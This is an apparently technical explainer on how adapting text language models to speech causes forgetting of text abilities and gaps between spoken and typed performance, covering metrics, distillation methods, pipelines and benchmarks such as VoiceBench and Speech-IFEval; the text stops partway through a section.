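# Preserving a Language Model's Text Abilities When It Is Trained on Speech

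## How a text language model is taught to hear and speak

A speech language model is a neural network that takes in spoken language, produces it, or both. Like the text models behind chatbots, it predicts the next item in a sequence. Developers usually take a finished text language model, called the backbone, and train it further until it can handle speech, rather than training one from scratch. This further training, called speech adaptation, can damage abilities the backbone already had.

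Developers accept the risk because text is much more plentiful than speech, and especially more plentiful than speech with transcripts. Language models read and write in tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with the 400,000 hours of VoxPopuli, a large public collection of recordings. At 25 tokens a second, VoxPopuli comes to 36 billion tokens, so FineWeb is roughly 400 times larger. That ratio understates the gap, because a speech token carries less content than a text token. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an average text token takes about 320 milliseconds to say, which would make VoxPopuli equivalent to at most 4.5 billion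 text tokens.

Speech collections also cover a narrow range of subjects. Cuervo and colleagues sorted samples from three collections into 64 subject areas. The web text was spread across many of them, while the two speech collections, one of read books and one mostly of conversation, were concentrated in a few. Even with more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, the Qwen team at Alibaba built the model in its *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) from the weights of an existing language model, Qwen3.5.

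### Two designs

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Speech can enter the model as ready-made vectors or as new tokens.

Suppose a user asks aloud, "What is the capital of Kenya?", which takes about two seconds. In the encoder design, a separate network turns the sound into vectors. Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceTextBlender*, used a speech encoder that had already learned speech recognition and that yields one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so the question becomes about 25 vectors. These mean nothing to the backbone yet. A smaller network, the modality adapter, converts them into vectors of the kind that the backbone uses for written words. With $S$ for the sound, $X$ for any accompanying text and $Y$ for the answer,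 the whole path is

$$Y = \mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{Cat}(\mathrm{Adp}(\mathrm{Enc}(S)),\ \mathrm{Emb}(X))\big),$$

where Enc is the encoder, Adp the adapter, Emb the backbone's own table of word vectors, and Cat simply joins the two sequences end to end. The backbone then writes "Nairobi" as it would for a typed question. In this system the encoder has 609 million parameters, the adapter 52 million and the backbone 2.5 billion.

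VoiceTextBlender outputs only text. To answer in speech, a model also needs a speech decoder. In LLaMA-Omni, another model of this design, the decoder takes in the backbone's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the backbone picks each word. The survey *WavChat* (2024) explains that the decoder stretches those states into a longer sequence, because one word takes many units of sound, and then predicts the sound units, which a vocoder turns into a waveform. Qwen3.5-Omni divides the work similarly on a far larger scale. Its Thinker component writes the text, and its Talker component produces speech from Thinker's text and internal vectors.

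The token design adds speech tokens to the model's vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues built their tokenizer by taking a speech recognition model and inserting a layer that replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The number of that entry is the speech token. At 12.5 tokens a second, the question about Kenya again becomes about 25 items, but they are now discrete tokens, like those for text. The new vocabulary is the union $V = V_{\text{lang}} \cup V_{\text{speech}}$, and the backbone learns what the speech tokens mean only through training. The compression also loses some accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues rebuilt recordings from the tokens and ran a recognizer on them, it got 8.4 percent of words wrong, compared with 4.6 percent for the original recordings.

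Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, added 10,000 speech tokens to a Llama model's vocabulary and trained it to answer spoken questions. The model first transcribes the question, then writes the answer as text, then repeats the answer word by word, following each word with its speech tokens. For the question about Kenya, it would transcribe the question, write "Nairobi", and then write "Nairobi" again followed by its speech tokens. A vocoder turns the speech tokens into audio. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* that generating text first lets the speech draw on what the backbone learned from far larger quantities of writing.

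The choice of design affects forgetting. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) points out that using continuous vectors as input leaves the language model's architecture unchanged. A developer can therefore, in principle, freeze the whole backbone and train only the parts around it. In the token design, the backbone itself has to predict speech, so part of it must change.

### The kinds of training

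Speech adaptation usually involves several kinds of training in sequence. In continued pre-training, the model predicts the next token in long stretches of speech, or of speech mixed with text, with no specific task. Zeng and colleagues trained a model this way on a trillion tokens. In speech recognition training, the model learns to transcribe recordings. In speech synthesis training, it learns to turn written sentences into speech. Hsiao and colleagues had to alternate written words and speech tokens in the output for this task too, because training often failed to converge otherwise. Spoken question answering combines the two skills, as the model learns to answer spoken questions in text, speech or both.

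Developers commonly teach these tasks by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference optimization tends to come last, and raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, or of responses that a judge scores highly. The Qwen team applied it to Talker, using response pairs based on human annotations.

Training on narrow task data affects how a model responds to other kinds of input. When Peng and colleagues gave purely spoken instructions to SALMONN, an earlier speech language model trained on recordings paired with written questions, it tended to transcribe the instructions instead of following them.

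### What the backbone has to lose

A modern text model acquires its abilities at different stages of training. Most of its knowledge of facts and languages comes from pre-training on trillions of tokens of text. Its reasoning also starts to develop there, and later training on problems with checkable answers strengthens it. It learns to follow instructions later, mainly through supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses. It also learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, from examples of suitable refusals and from preference optimization. Developers of speech language models often start from a text model that has completed all these stages so that the speech model inherits its abilities.

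These abilities all share the same weights. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on that batch, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the batch holds only recordings and transcripts, the calculation doesn't measure whether the model can still solve a written equation. A speech recognition corpus also contains no examples of refusals, since the right response to every recording is its transcript. Training therefore adjusts the weights that old and new tasks share to suit only the new task. One step does little harm, but adaptation takes many thousands of steps. The resulting loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can occur whenever a neural network trains on one kind of data after another.

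Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, looked for the damage inside LLaMA-Omni. They scored the importance of a weight $\theta_i$ by how much the model's error $L$ would change if that weight were zero, which they approximated as

$$I_i(\theta) \approx \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i \right|.$$

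As a check, they deleted weights from the 8-billion-parameter version and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. With written input, deleting a random 3 percent of the weights raised perplexity from 3.1 to 5.5, while deleting the 3 percent with the highest scores raised it to 260,000. The model's command of language evidently depends heavily on a small share of its weights, and disturbing them does serious harm.

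Wang and colleagues then compared the model before and after training all its weights on spoken questions. The weights' importance for text had fallen across the layers, and accuracy on typed questions had dropped from 84.7 to 80.0 percent on one test and from 58.7 to 55.7 percent on another. They regard the shift in importance as the main cause of the drop. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation: gentler training methods that shifted importance less also reduced accuracy less.

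*Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) studies language models adapted to transcribe speech as it arrives. When given plain Japanese text after this training, two baseline models put 52 and 78 percent of their probability on special tokens used only for speech recognition, even though there was no recording to transcribe. Even when only text tokens were counted, every adapted model predicted text much worse than the original model had.

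The loss is often too small to be called "catastrophic." In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, the fall was only three to five points. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) also found less forgetting in its comparison models than expected, and suggests that the small amount of extra training data may be the reason.

### The pipeline alternative

Developers can avoid degrading a text model's abilities by never training it on speech. A pipeline, or cascade, chains three models: a recognizer turns the spoken question into text, an unmodified text model answers it, and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. Since the text model's weights don't change, it answers typed prompts exactly as before. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* treats recognition followed by a text model as the upper reference point on text-oriented tasks for this reason. Recognition errors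 can still spoil the text model's input and carry through to the spoken answer.

Pipelines are hard to beat on tasks where the words alone determine the answer. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four speech language models with pipelines built on Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer. On tests such as classifying news stories and answering common-sense questions, the pipelines equaled or beat all three models with public weights. Billa also paired Whisper with the language model used as the backbone of Ultravox, one of those three. When this pipeline and Ultravox both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96 percent of the time, which suggests that Ultravox works much like a pipeline.

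What a transcript throws away is everything about the voice except the words. Billa defines the acoustic surplus of a task as

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

the information that the audio $A$ gives about the right answer $Y$, less the information that the transcript $T$ gives. For a factual question the surplus is near zero. It is larger for sarcasm, where the tone can reverse the meaning of the words, and for anything that depends on who is speaking or in what mood. Timing goes too: a transcript doesn't show a hesitation or an interruption, and running three models in series adds delay of its own.

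A model that receives audio doesn't necessarily use it. On lines from the television series *Friends*, Billa's strongest pipeline identified the speaker's emotion correctly 51.8 percent of the time from the transcript alone, while the three audio models with public weights scored between 30 and 44 percent. On sarcasm, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1 percent against the pipeline's 60.0, though some of that advantage may come from a stronger language model. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use the sound better.

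OpenAI has moved between the two approaches. In *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that the company's first voice mode was a three-part pipeline that lost tone, emotion and background sound and could not laugh or sing. GPT-4o replaced it with a single model in May 2024. GPT-Live, from July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time but calls a separate model in the background for hard questions. This brings back the separate reasoning model, but with a speech model in front of it instead of a transcript. The version for developers can also hand deeper reasoning to other models, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published that September.

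Most research takes the other course and tries to make one model good at both. Remedies include mixing text into the speech training and restricting how far the weights can move. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) proposes freezing the original layers and adding new ones. Large losses are not inevitable. The bigger version of Qwen3.5-Omni scores 85.9 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 86.8 for its text counterpart, and both score 89.7 on a test of instruction following. But its training combined several remedies with nearly a trillion tokens of text, so the result can't show which of these kept the losses small. Freezing the backbone is the surest way to keep its text abilities, but Peng and colleagues found that it can leave a model worse at speech. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring both how much of the backbone's ability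 it keeps and how well the model still learns to listen and talk.

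## Forgetting text abilities and failing to use them on speech

A speech language model can get a spoken question wrong for two reasons. Speech adaptation may have damaged the ability the question requires, in which case the model will also do worse when the question is typed. Or the model may still have the ability but be unable to use it on speech. Evaluations that only compare a speech model with its text backbone measure the combined loss. In *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific voice assistants, nearly every speech model scored below its backbone, most by more than 5 percent and two by more than 10. We can't tell from those figures how much ability the models had lost and how much they were failing to use. Developers need to know this because protecting the backbone's weights won't help a model that still has the knowledge but can't use it on speech.

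### Two distances

Cuervo and colleagues define each loss as a distance between two sets of predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution of next-token probabilities, $B$, lies from another, $A$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \parallel B) = \sum_x A(x)\,\log\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when $B$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $A$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ generally changes the result.

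Let $Q_\phi$ be the backbone and $P_\theta$ the adapted model. Let $w$ be a written passage and $c$ the same passage with some or all of its words spoken. Forgetting $F$ and misalignment $M$ are then

$$F = \sum_{w} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i}) \parallel P_\theta(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i})\big),$$

$$M = \sum_{(w,c)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i}) \parallel P_\theta(w_{i+1}\mid c_{\le i})\big).$$

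Forgetting compares two models on the same text. Misalignment compares the adapted model's predictions on text with its own predictions on equivalent speech. (This sense of the word has nothing to do with misaligned values.)

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "yes" and "no", and the question is whether Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. The backbone, reading the question, gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. After speech adaptation the model gives "yes" 0.8 when it reads the question and 0.4 when it hears it. With natural logarithms,

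$$F = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037, \qquad M = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.335.$$

The adapted model is a little less confident when asked in text but still answers correctly, whereas it answers "no" when asked in speech. Someone who tested it only on speech might conclude that it had forgotten the capital of Kenya.

### What the distances predict

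Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a text model with 3 billion parameters, to see how the two quantities relate to accuracy. They trained some on natural recordings, the narrow collections of conversation and books read aloud mentioned earlier, and others on synthetic speech made from more varied educational web pages.

The training objective varied too. Likelihood training raises the probability of the word that actually comes next in the transcript. Distillation uses the original backbone as a teacher. The backbone reads a passage, the adapted model receives it partly as speech, and training pulls the adapted model's whole distribution toward the backbone's:

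$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DIST}} = \sum_{(w,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i}) \parallel P_\theta(w_{i+1}\mid c_{\le i})\big),$$

where the inner sum covers only positions at which the next item is text. In the Nairobi example this loss is about 0.551. Likelihood training would only teach the model that the next word was "yes", whereas distillation also passes on the backbone's one-in-ten chance of "no". A weight $\alpha$ blends the two objectives, from pure likelihood at $\alpha=0$ to pure distillation at $\alpha=1$.

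The team tried five values of $\alpha$ and between 2 and 12 billion training tokens. They measured forgetting and misalignment on held-out web text and its spoken version, then tested each model on typed and spoken versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For the models trained on natural recordings, they calculated how much of the variation in accuracy forgetting and misalignment each explained. They computed this share, called R², by predicting each model's accuracy from a line fitted to all the other models.

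| Predictor | R² for accuracy on speech | R² for accuracy on text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Forgetting alone | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Misalignment, once forgetting is known | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Forgetting, once misalignment is known | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Each distance alone predicts both speech and text accuracy to some degree, because models with more forgetting also tended to have more misalignment. The lower two rows give partial R², which separates the contributions of the two distances. After controlling for forgetting, misalignment still explains over half of the remaining variation in speech accuracy and none in text accuracy. After controlling for misalignment, forgetting explains almost none of the remaining variation in speech accuracy but about a third in text accuracy.

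This is good evidence that the two distances carry different information, but weaker evidence that reducing either one will raise accuracy. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply only 30 data points, all from one backbone and one speech encoder. The models also differed in objective and amount of training, either of which could affect accuracy independently of the distances. With objective and amount of training held constant, misalignment's own contribution on speech fell to 0.34 and forgetting's on text to 0.23. In a related analysis with the same controls, the amount of training was far more strongly associated with speech accuracy than misalignment was (partial R² of 0.87 versus 0.33).

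A model trained on the synthetic speech by likelihood alone was an exception. It did better on spoken questions than other models with lower misalignment, so the relationship in the table may not hold for other kinds of training data.

A high R² also doesn't mean an effect is large. Likelihood training caused more forgetting than distillation did, but average text accuracy barely changed.

### Narrow data and the choice of objective

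During likelihood training on the natural recordings, misalignment on web text kept growing. More speech made the model worse at treating speech like text, at least on subjects the recordings didn't cover. Broader synthetic data lowered the misalignment, but it still rose with further training, and the model forgot slightly more of its text abilities.

Any amount of distillation reversed the trend. Misalignment then followed

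$$M = E + B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is a floor that further training can't get below. On natural recordings the floor was 0.32 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 0.13 with pure distillation. With pure distillation on the synthetic web speech it was 0.04.

Cuervo and colleagues built their method, SALAD, on these results. It first distills on about 142,000 hours of natural recordings, then adds synthetic speech equal to 1 percent of that data. To choose the text for the synthetic speech, the method sorts web text into 128 clusters, measures misalignment in each, and samples most heavily where misalignment is highest. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this selection scored 76.7 percent on spoken OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, compared with 71.9 percent for the same amount of randomly chosen text. It made little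 or no difference on stories and everyday physical reasoning. Because only the choice of text differed, this comparison is better evidence than the regressions that gaps in the subjects covered by the speech training data caused part of the model's trouble with speech.

SALAD kept the backbone's text accuracy, which the team credits to distillation. But a third of its training batches, in both stages, also contained ordinary text. The distillation loss has no term for purely written input, so it doesn't directly prevent forgetting. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) applies a similar loss to models that also speak, and also adds batches of text.

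Distillation can also make a speech model worse. In *X-OPD*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-Omni, a speech model whose scores were on average 11.3 percent below its text counterpart's on spoken prompts and 5.5 percent below on typed ones. Distillation with the same direction of KL divergence increased those drops to 20.2 and 15.8 percent. The team's own method, in which the model generates answers and the text model scores each token, reduced them to 3.4 and 1.0 percent. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Cuervo's team trained a text-only model on speech, while Cao's used only about 28,000 prompts to retrain a model that had already had extensive speech training.

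### Telling the losses apart

Accuracy reflects the same distinction, but more roughly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost in tests by Cuervo and colleagues, each compared with the backbone answering typed questions.

| Model | Points lost on typed questions | Points lost on spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 13.6 | 20.1 |
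| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| SALAD-7B | −0.9 | 6.2 |

Qwen2-Audio kept nearly all of its text ability but failed to use much of it on speech. About two thirds of GLM-4-Voice's loss on speech also appeared on text. SALAD-7B forgot nothing that these tests could detect, but it scored 6 points lower when the questions were spoken.

A model with a frozen backbone can't forget its text abilities, but it may still fail to use them on speech. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists two such models. DeSTA2.5-Audio averaged 73.3 percent on typed questions and 67.5 percent on spoken ones. AlignChat scored 77.7 and 77.6 percent, so a model with a frozen backbone can do about as well on spoken questions as on typed ones, at least on multiple-choice tests.

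In the opposite case, a model does about equally badly in both modes. On the three benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Omni fell an average of 15.7 percent below its backbone on speech and 14.5 percent on text, so making its spoken answers as good as its typed ones would recover very little. Voxtral-Mini, another speech model, fell 32.8 percent on speech and 9.9 percent on text, so it had much more to gain from closing that gap.

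A model can score equally well on speech and text and still treat them differently, because it may get different questions wrong in each. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni 1,000 reasoning questions as both text and speech. It answered 233 correctly only as text and 107 correctly only as speech. Accuracy was therefore 12.6 points higher on text, but the model got 34 percent of the questions right in one form and wrong in the other.

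Forgetting, as defined above, counts every change in the model's predictions, including improvements, so it can be large even when nothing of value is lost. If the backbone would write "Nairobi is the capital" and the adapted model writes "The capital is Nairobi", both are right, but their predictions differ sharply from the first word. The measure also depends on which tokens it includes. In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, the proposed model, unlike its baselines, gave almost no probability to recognition-only tokens when it read plain text. Its advantage over them in predicting text shrank substantially when the calculation excluded those tokens.

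A single measurement also cannot show whether a loss is permanent. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance dropped sharply at the start of training but the ability could still be recovered. It therefore tracks models throughout training to distinguish temporary drops from lasting ones.

### Harder questions

The loss on speech depends heavily on the task. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, compared their model, TextPro-SLM, with two others on ordinary question answering and on spoken mathematics. They measured the loss as the backbone's accuracy on typed questions minus the speech model's accuracy on spoken ones.

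| Model | Gap on ordinary questions | Gap on mathematics | Gap on college mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.1 | 19.7 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.5 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| TextPro-SLM | 0.7 | 5.0 | 10.9 |

Benchmarks of everyday knowledge evidently understate the problem. But the comparison doesn't include the speech models' scores on typed math problems, so forgetting may explain some of the wider gap. The team also limited answers to 512 tokens, which could penalize models that reason at length.

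TextPro-SLM feeds its backbone a transcript and a vector that summarizes how the words sounded. In a side experiment, the unmodified backbone averaged 79.7 percent on ordinary questions when given these transcripts. After training only on tasks such as recognizing emotion, age and accent, it averaged 69.9 percent. Since the words still arrived as text, most of that drop probably came from forgetting in the backbone. When the training also included answers from the original text model, the average was 82.5 percent.

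Sometimes one kind of question accounts for most of the gap between a model's text and speech scores. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two speech models on several reasoning tasks, including "web of lies", which gives a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth. The models scored 86.8 and 91.6 percent on this task in text, but both performed at chance in speech. With the task excluded, one model did slightly better on speech than on text, and the other's gap shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9. Prompting the models to list the people involved before reasoning raised their speech scores by 16.4 and 24.4 points. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the models must already have had part of the ability they seemed to lack.

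People also phrase things differently when they talk. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) reworded written benchmark questions in a casual spoken style and gave them to five models. Accuracy fell reliably in 21 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and rose reliably in one. A test that compares polished written questions with natural speech therefore measures the effects of both wording and sound. The definition of misalignment avoids this by requiring equivalent content in speech and text, and most of the studies here meet that requirement by synthesizing speech from the written questions.

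### When the model has to talk

Forgetting and misalignment both concern what goes into a model, but the form of its output can also lower accuracy. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, gave Step-Audio-2-mini spoken mathematics questions and asked it to answer either in text alone or in text interleaved with speech tokens. The text was correct 75.3 percent of the time when produced alone and 32.5 percent when interleaved with speech. The weights and recordings were the same in both conditions, so neither $F$ nor $M$ would reflect the difference. In interleaved output, the model's own speech tokens become part of the context for its next word, and they seem to disrupt its reasoning.

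The team then trained the model to match its own text-only predictions while speaking. This raised the accuracy of the interleaved text to 58.9 percent. The accuracy of the transcribed audio rose only from 28.7 to 36.2 percent, so much of the gain in the text did not carry over to the speech.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, studied open-ended continuation instead of question answering. They started from one small text model and trained three versions on matched data: one that writes, one that speaks, and one that speaks while also producing an internal stream of text. They transcribed the continuations where necessary and measured their perplexity with a separate language model. On conversational data, perplexity was about 30 for writing, 53 for speech with internal text, and 187 for speech alone. The sequences of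 speech sounds were about equally realistic with and without the text, but the speech-only model lacked coherent content. Adding text made the generated voice less like the speaker in the prompt.

### Similar inside, different answers

Speech models often convert speech into something like text internally. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) decoded the hidden states of models trained on mixed sequences of speech and text. In one Llama-based model, text tokens dominated the middle layers even when both input and output were speech. The word being spoken was among the ten most likely tokens in at least one layer about 62 percent of the time, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. Models with more of this hidden transcription tended to recall more facts from spoken prompts. Billa also found transcripts emerging in the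 hidden states of speech models and showed that the models depend on these text representations to do their tasks.

Making speech vectors more similar to text vectors does not always improve a model's performance, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* They measured similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same internal structure. At the backbone's input, four existing models scored between 0.36 and 0.43. The team's own model reached 0.64 and performed well. A variant with a different alignment loss reached 0.71 but did worse on a test of spoken reasoning, scoring 48.8 compared with the main model's 52.9.

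Hsu and colleagues found a similar mismatch deeper in the network. In Qwen2.5-Omni and another model, MiniCPM-o, the vectors for spoken and typed versions of a question became similar in the middle layers, but in the last layers the two versions led to different preferences among the possible answers. In Qwen2-Audio, the vectors never became strongly similar, which fits its small loss on typed questions and large loss on spoken ones in Cuervo's tests. Qwen2-Audio therefore needs repair in the layers where speech first takes on meaning, while the other two models need it in the layers where the model chooses an answer.

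Simple changes to the audio fixed some of the errors. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 178 questions correctly from text but not from speech. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster fixed 61 of these, and trimming the silences fixed 68. Overall accuracy rose by only about 2 points, because the same changes made some correct answers wrong.

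## Measuring how much text ability survives

To tell whether an adapted model has lost an ability or fails to use it on speech, a developer needs three scores: the original backbone's score on written prompts, the adapted model's score on the same written prompts, and the adapted model's score on spoken versions of them.

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) reported all three for LLaMA-Omni in *VoiceBench*, a benchmark that mainly tests how voice assistants respond to spoken prompts. It covers general knowledge, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers adapted existing written tests, had GPT-4o rewrite anything hard to pronounce, and synthesized most of the recordings. They also ran the recordings through a pipeline of Whisper and LLaMA-Omni's unmodified backbone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All scores below are percentages.

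| Test | Backbone, typed | LLaMA-Omni, typed | LLaMA-Omni, spoken | Whisper and backbone, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.9 | 45.4 | 10.2 | 65.4 |
| Knowledge (MMSU) | 66.2 | 59.0 | 25.9 | 62.4 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 72.5 | 79.3 | 27.5 | 81.5 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 96.5 | 98.5 | 11.4 | 98.1 |

LLaMA-Omni's instruction-following score fell 28.5 points because of forgetting and another 35.2 when the prompts were spoken. Forgetting lowered its knowledge score by only 7 points, but when the questions were spoken, the model did little better than guessing among the four options. It refused nearly every typed harmful request but only 11 percent of spoken ones. Typed tests alone would have missed this problem, and without them a developer might have blamed forgetting.

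The science scores show why the prompts have to match. The unmodified backbone scored 9 points higher on Whisper's transcripts of the spoken questions than on the original text. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the wording or layout of the questions probably made the difference. That effect is larger than the 7 points LLaMA-Omni appears to have gained on typed questions.

Chen and colleagues left mathematics and computer science questions out of VoiceBench because such questions suit speech poorly, so a developer needs a separate test of reasoning. Synthetic speech also inflates some models' scores. On a set of everyday questions, with answers scored from 1 to 5, the model VITA averaged 3.21 with synthetic recordings and 2.15 with real ones.

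### Speech-IFEval

IFEval, the instruction-following test in the table, consists of written prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) extends the idea to models that receive a recording together with a written instruction. It is designed to measure whether a model follows instructions separately from how well it perceives the recording.

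The test prompts start with a recording and a question about it from an existing benchmark, such as a request to transcribe the speech or name the speaker's emotion. Some prompts add a constraint unrelated to the sound, such as answering in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format. Others ask for creative writing, such as a story of at least 100 words based on the recording, or for step-by-step reasoning.

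A program then checks whether the response meets the constraint, not whether its content is right. A model that mishears "ship" as "sheep" still passes if it writes "SHEEP". The step-by-step prompts are harder to check by rule, so GPT-4o judges whether the reasoning in the response is coherent. The overall score, IFrate, is the average of the pass rates for closed questions, creative writing and step-by-step reasoning.

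For the reference score, the backbone receives the same instructions, with a text description in place of the recording. Whisper supplies the transcript, and two other models label the speaker's emotion and gender. The backbone might read "How are you (Gender: Male, Emotion: Happy)". Both systems use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the comparison. The forgetting rate is the relative difference between the two scores:

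$$\Delta = \frac{\text{IFrate}_{\text{speech model}} - \text{IFrate}_{\text{backbone}}}{\text{IFrate}_{\text{backbone}}}.$$

SALMONN scored 36.89 and its backbone 74.07, so

$$\Delta = \frac{36.89 - 74.07}{74.07} \approx -50.2\%.$$

DeSTA2 scored 89.23 against 92.53, which gives a rate of −3.6 percent. The table lists all five speech models for which Lu and colleagues could calculate a rate.

| Speech model | Backbone | Backbone's IFrate | Speech model's IFrate | Forgetting rate |
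|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.73 | 29.19 | −54.9% |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.07 | 36.89 | −50.2% |
| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.34 | 60.20 | −17.9% |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.53 | 76.13 | −17.7% |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.53 | 89.23 | −3.6% |

BLSP-emo and DiVA fell by almost the same proportion, but DiVA's score is 16 points higher because it started from a stronger backbone. Using the wrong reference can distort the rate badly. LTU-AS would appear to have lost 68 percent if it were measured against Llama 3 instead of its own backbone.

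The average also hides how much the losses vary by task. SALMONN's pass rate dropped from 78 to 61 percent on creative writing and from 72 to 12 percent on step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on narrow speech tasks taught SALMONN and LTU-AS to answer in rigid formats. Scaling down SALMONN's speech-trained weight changes restored most of the score but made it somewhat worse at its speech tasks.

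Qwen-Audio-Chat (which scored 33.0) and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct (47.1) have no forgetting rate because their developers started from Qwen-7B, which had been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned. It learned to follow instructions during the speech training, so there is no earlier score to compare. The instruction-tuned version, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 73.3, but using it as the reference would count an ability the backbone never had as forgotten. A developer could still check whether such a model had lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) tests models without instruction tuning by putting a few worked examples in the prompt to show them the answer format.

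Adding a constraint also changed how well some models answered the underlying question. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct recognized emotions correctly 67.5 percent of the time with the plain question and 39.5 percent with a formatting request added. DeSTA2's accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 58.5 percent. If a developer changes the formatting request between the tests before and after speech training, a drop caused by the prompt may look like forgetting.

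### Speech in the prompt

Speech-IFEval's constraints don't depend on the audio, but the speech model still receives a recording in its prompt, while its backbone receives a text description. Because the two models differ in both weights and input, the forgetting rate reflects misalignment between speech and text as well as forgetting.

In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, Held, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the weights of Llama 3 frozen while training DiVA, so DiVA can't have forgotten any text abilities. Its forgetting rate of −17.7 percent must come from the difference in input. Much of the loss came from instructions to use bullet points, which DiVA followed 33 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for Llama 3 when given the description as text. DiVA also did worse with speech on VoiceBench, scoring 68.7 percent on typed instructions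 and 34.9 percent on spoken ones.

Testing the adapted model on the same transcript and labels as its backbone, with no recording, would separate forgetting from misalignment. Any shortfall from the backbone's score on that test would be forgetting, and any further shortfall with the recording would be misalignment. Without that test, SALMONN's −50 percent can't be divided between the two. DeSTA2's small rate is easier to interpret, because both losses must be small unless a gain in one offsets a loss in the other.

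### Different tests, opposite results

Testing with text alone gives a cleaner measure of forgetting. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested C-Gate this way, a speech model they built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained part of the backbone on speech recognition, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning questions. They gave C-Gate and the original model the same written questions, with the same chat template, decoding settings and scoring program.

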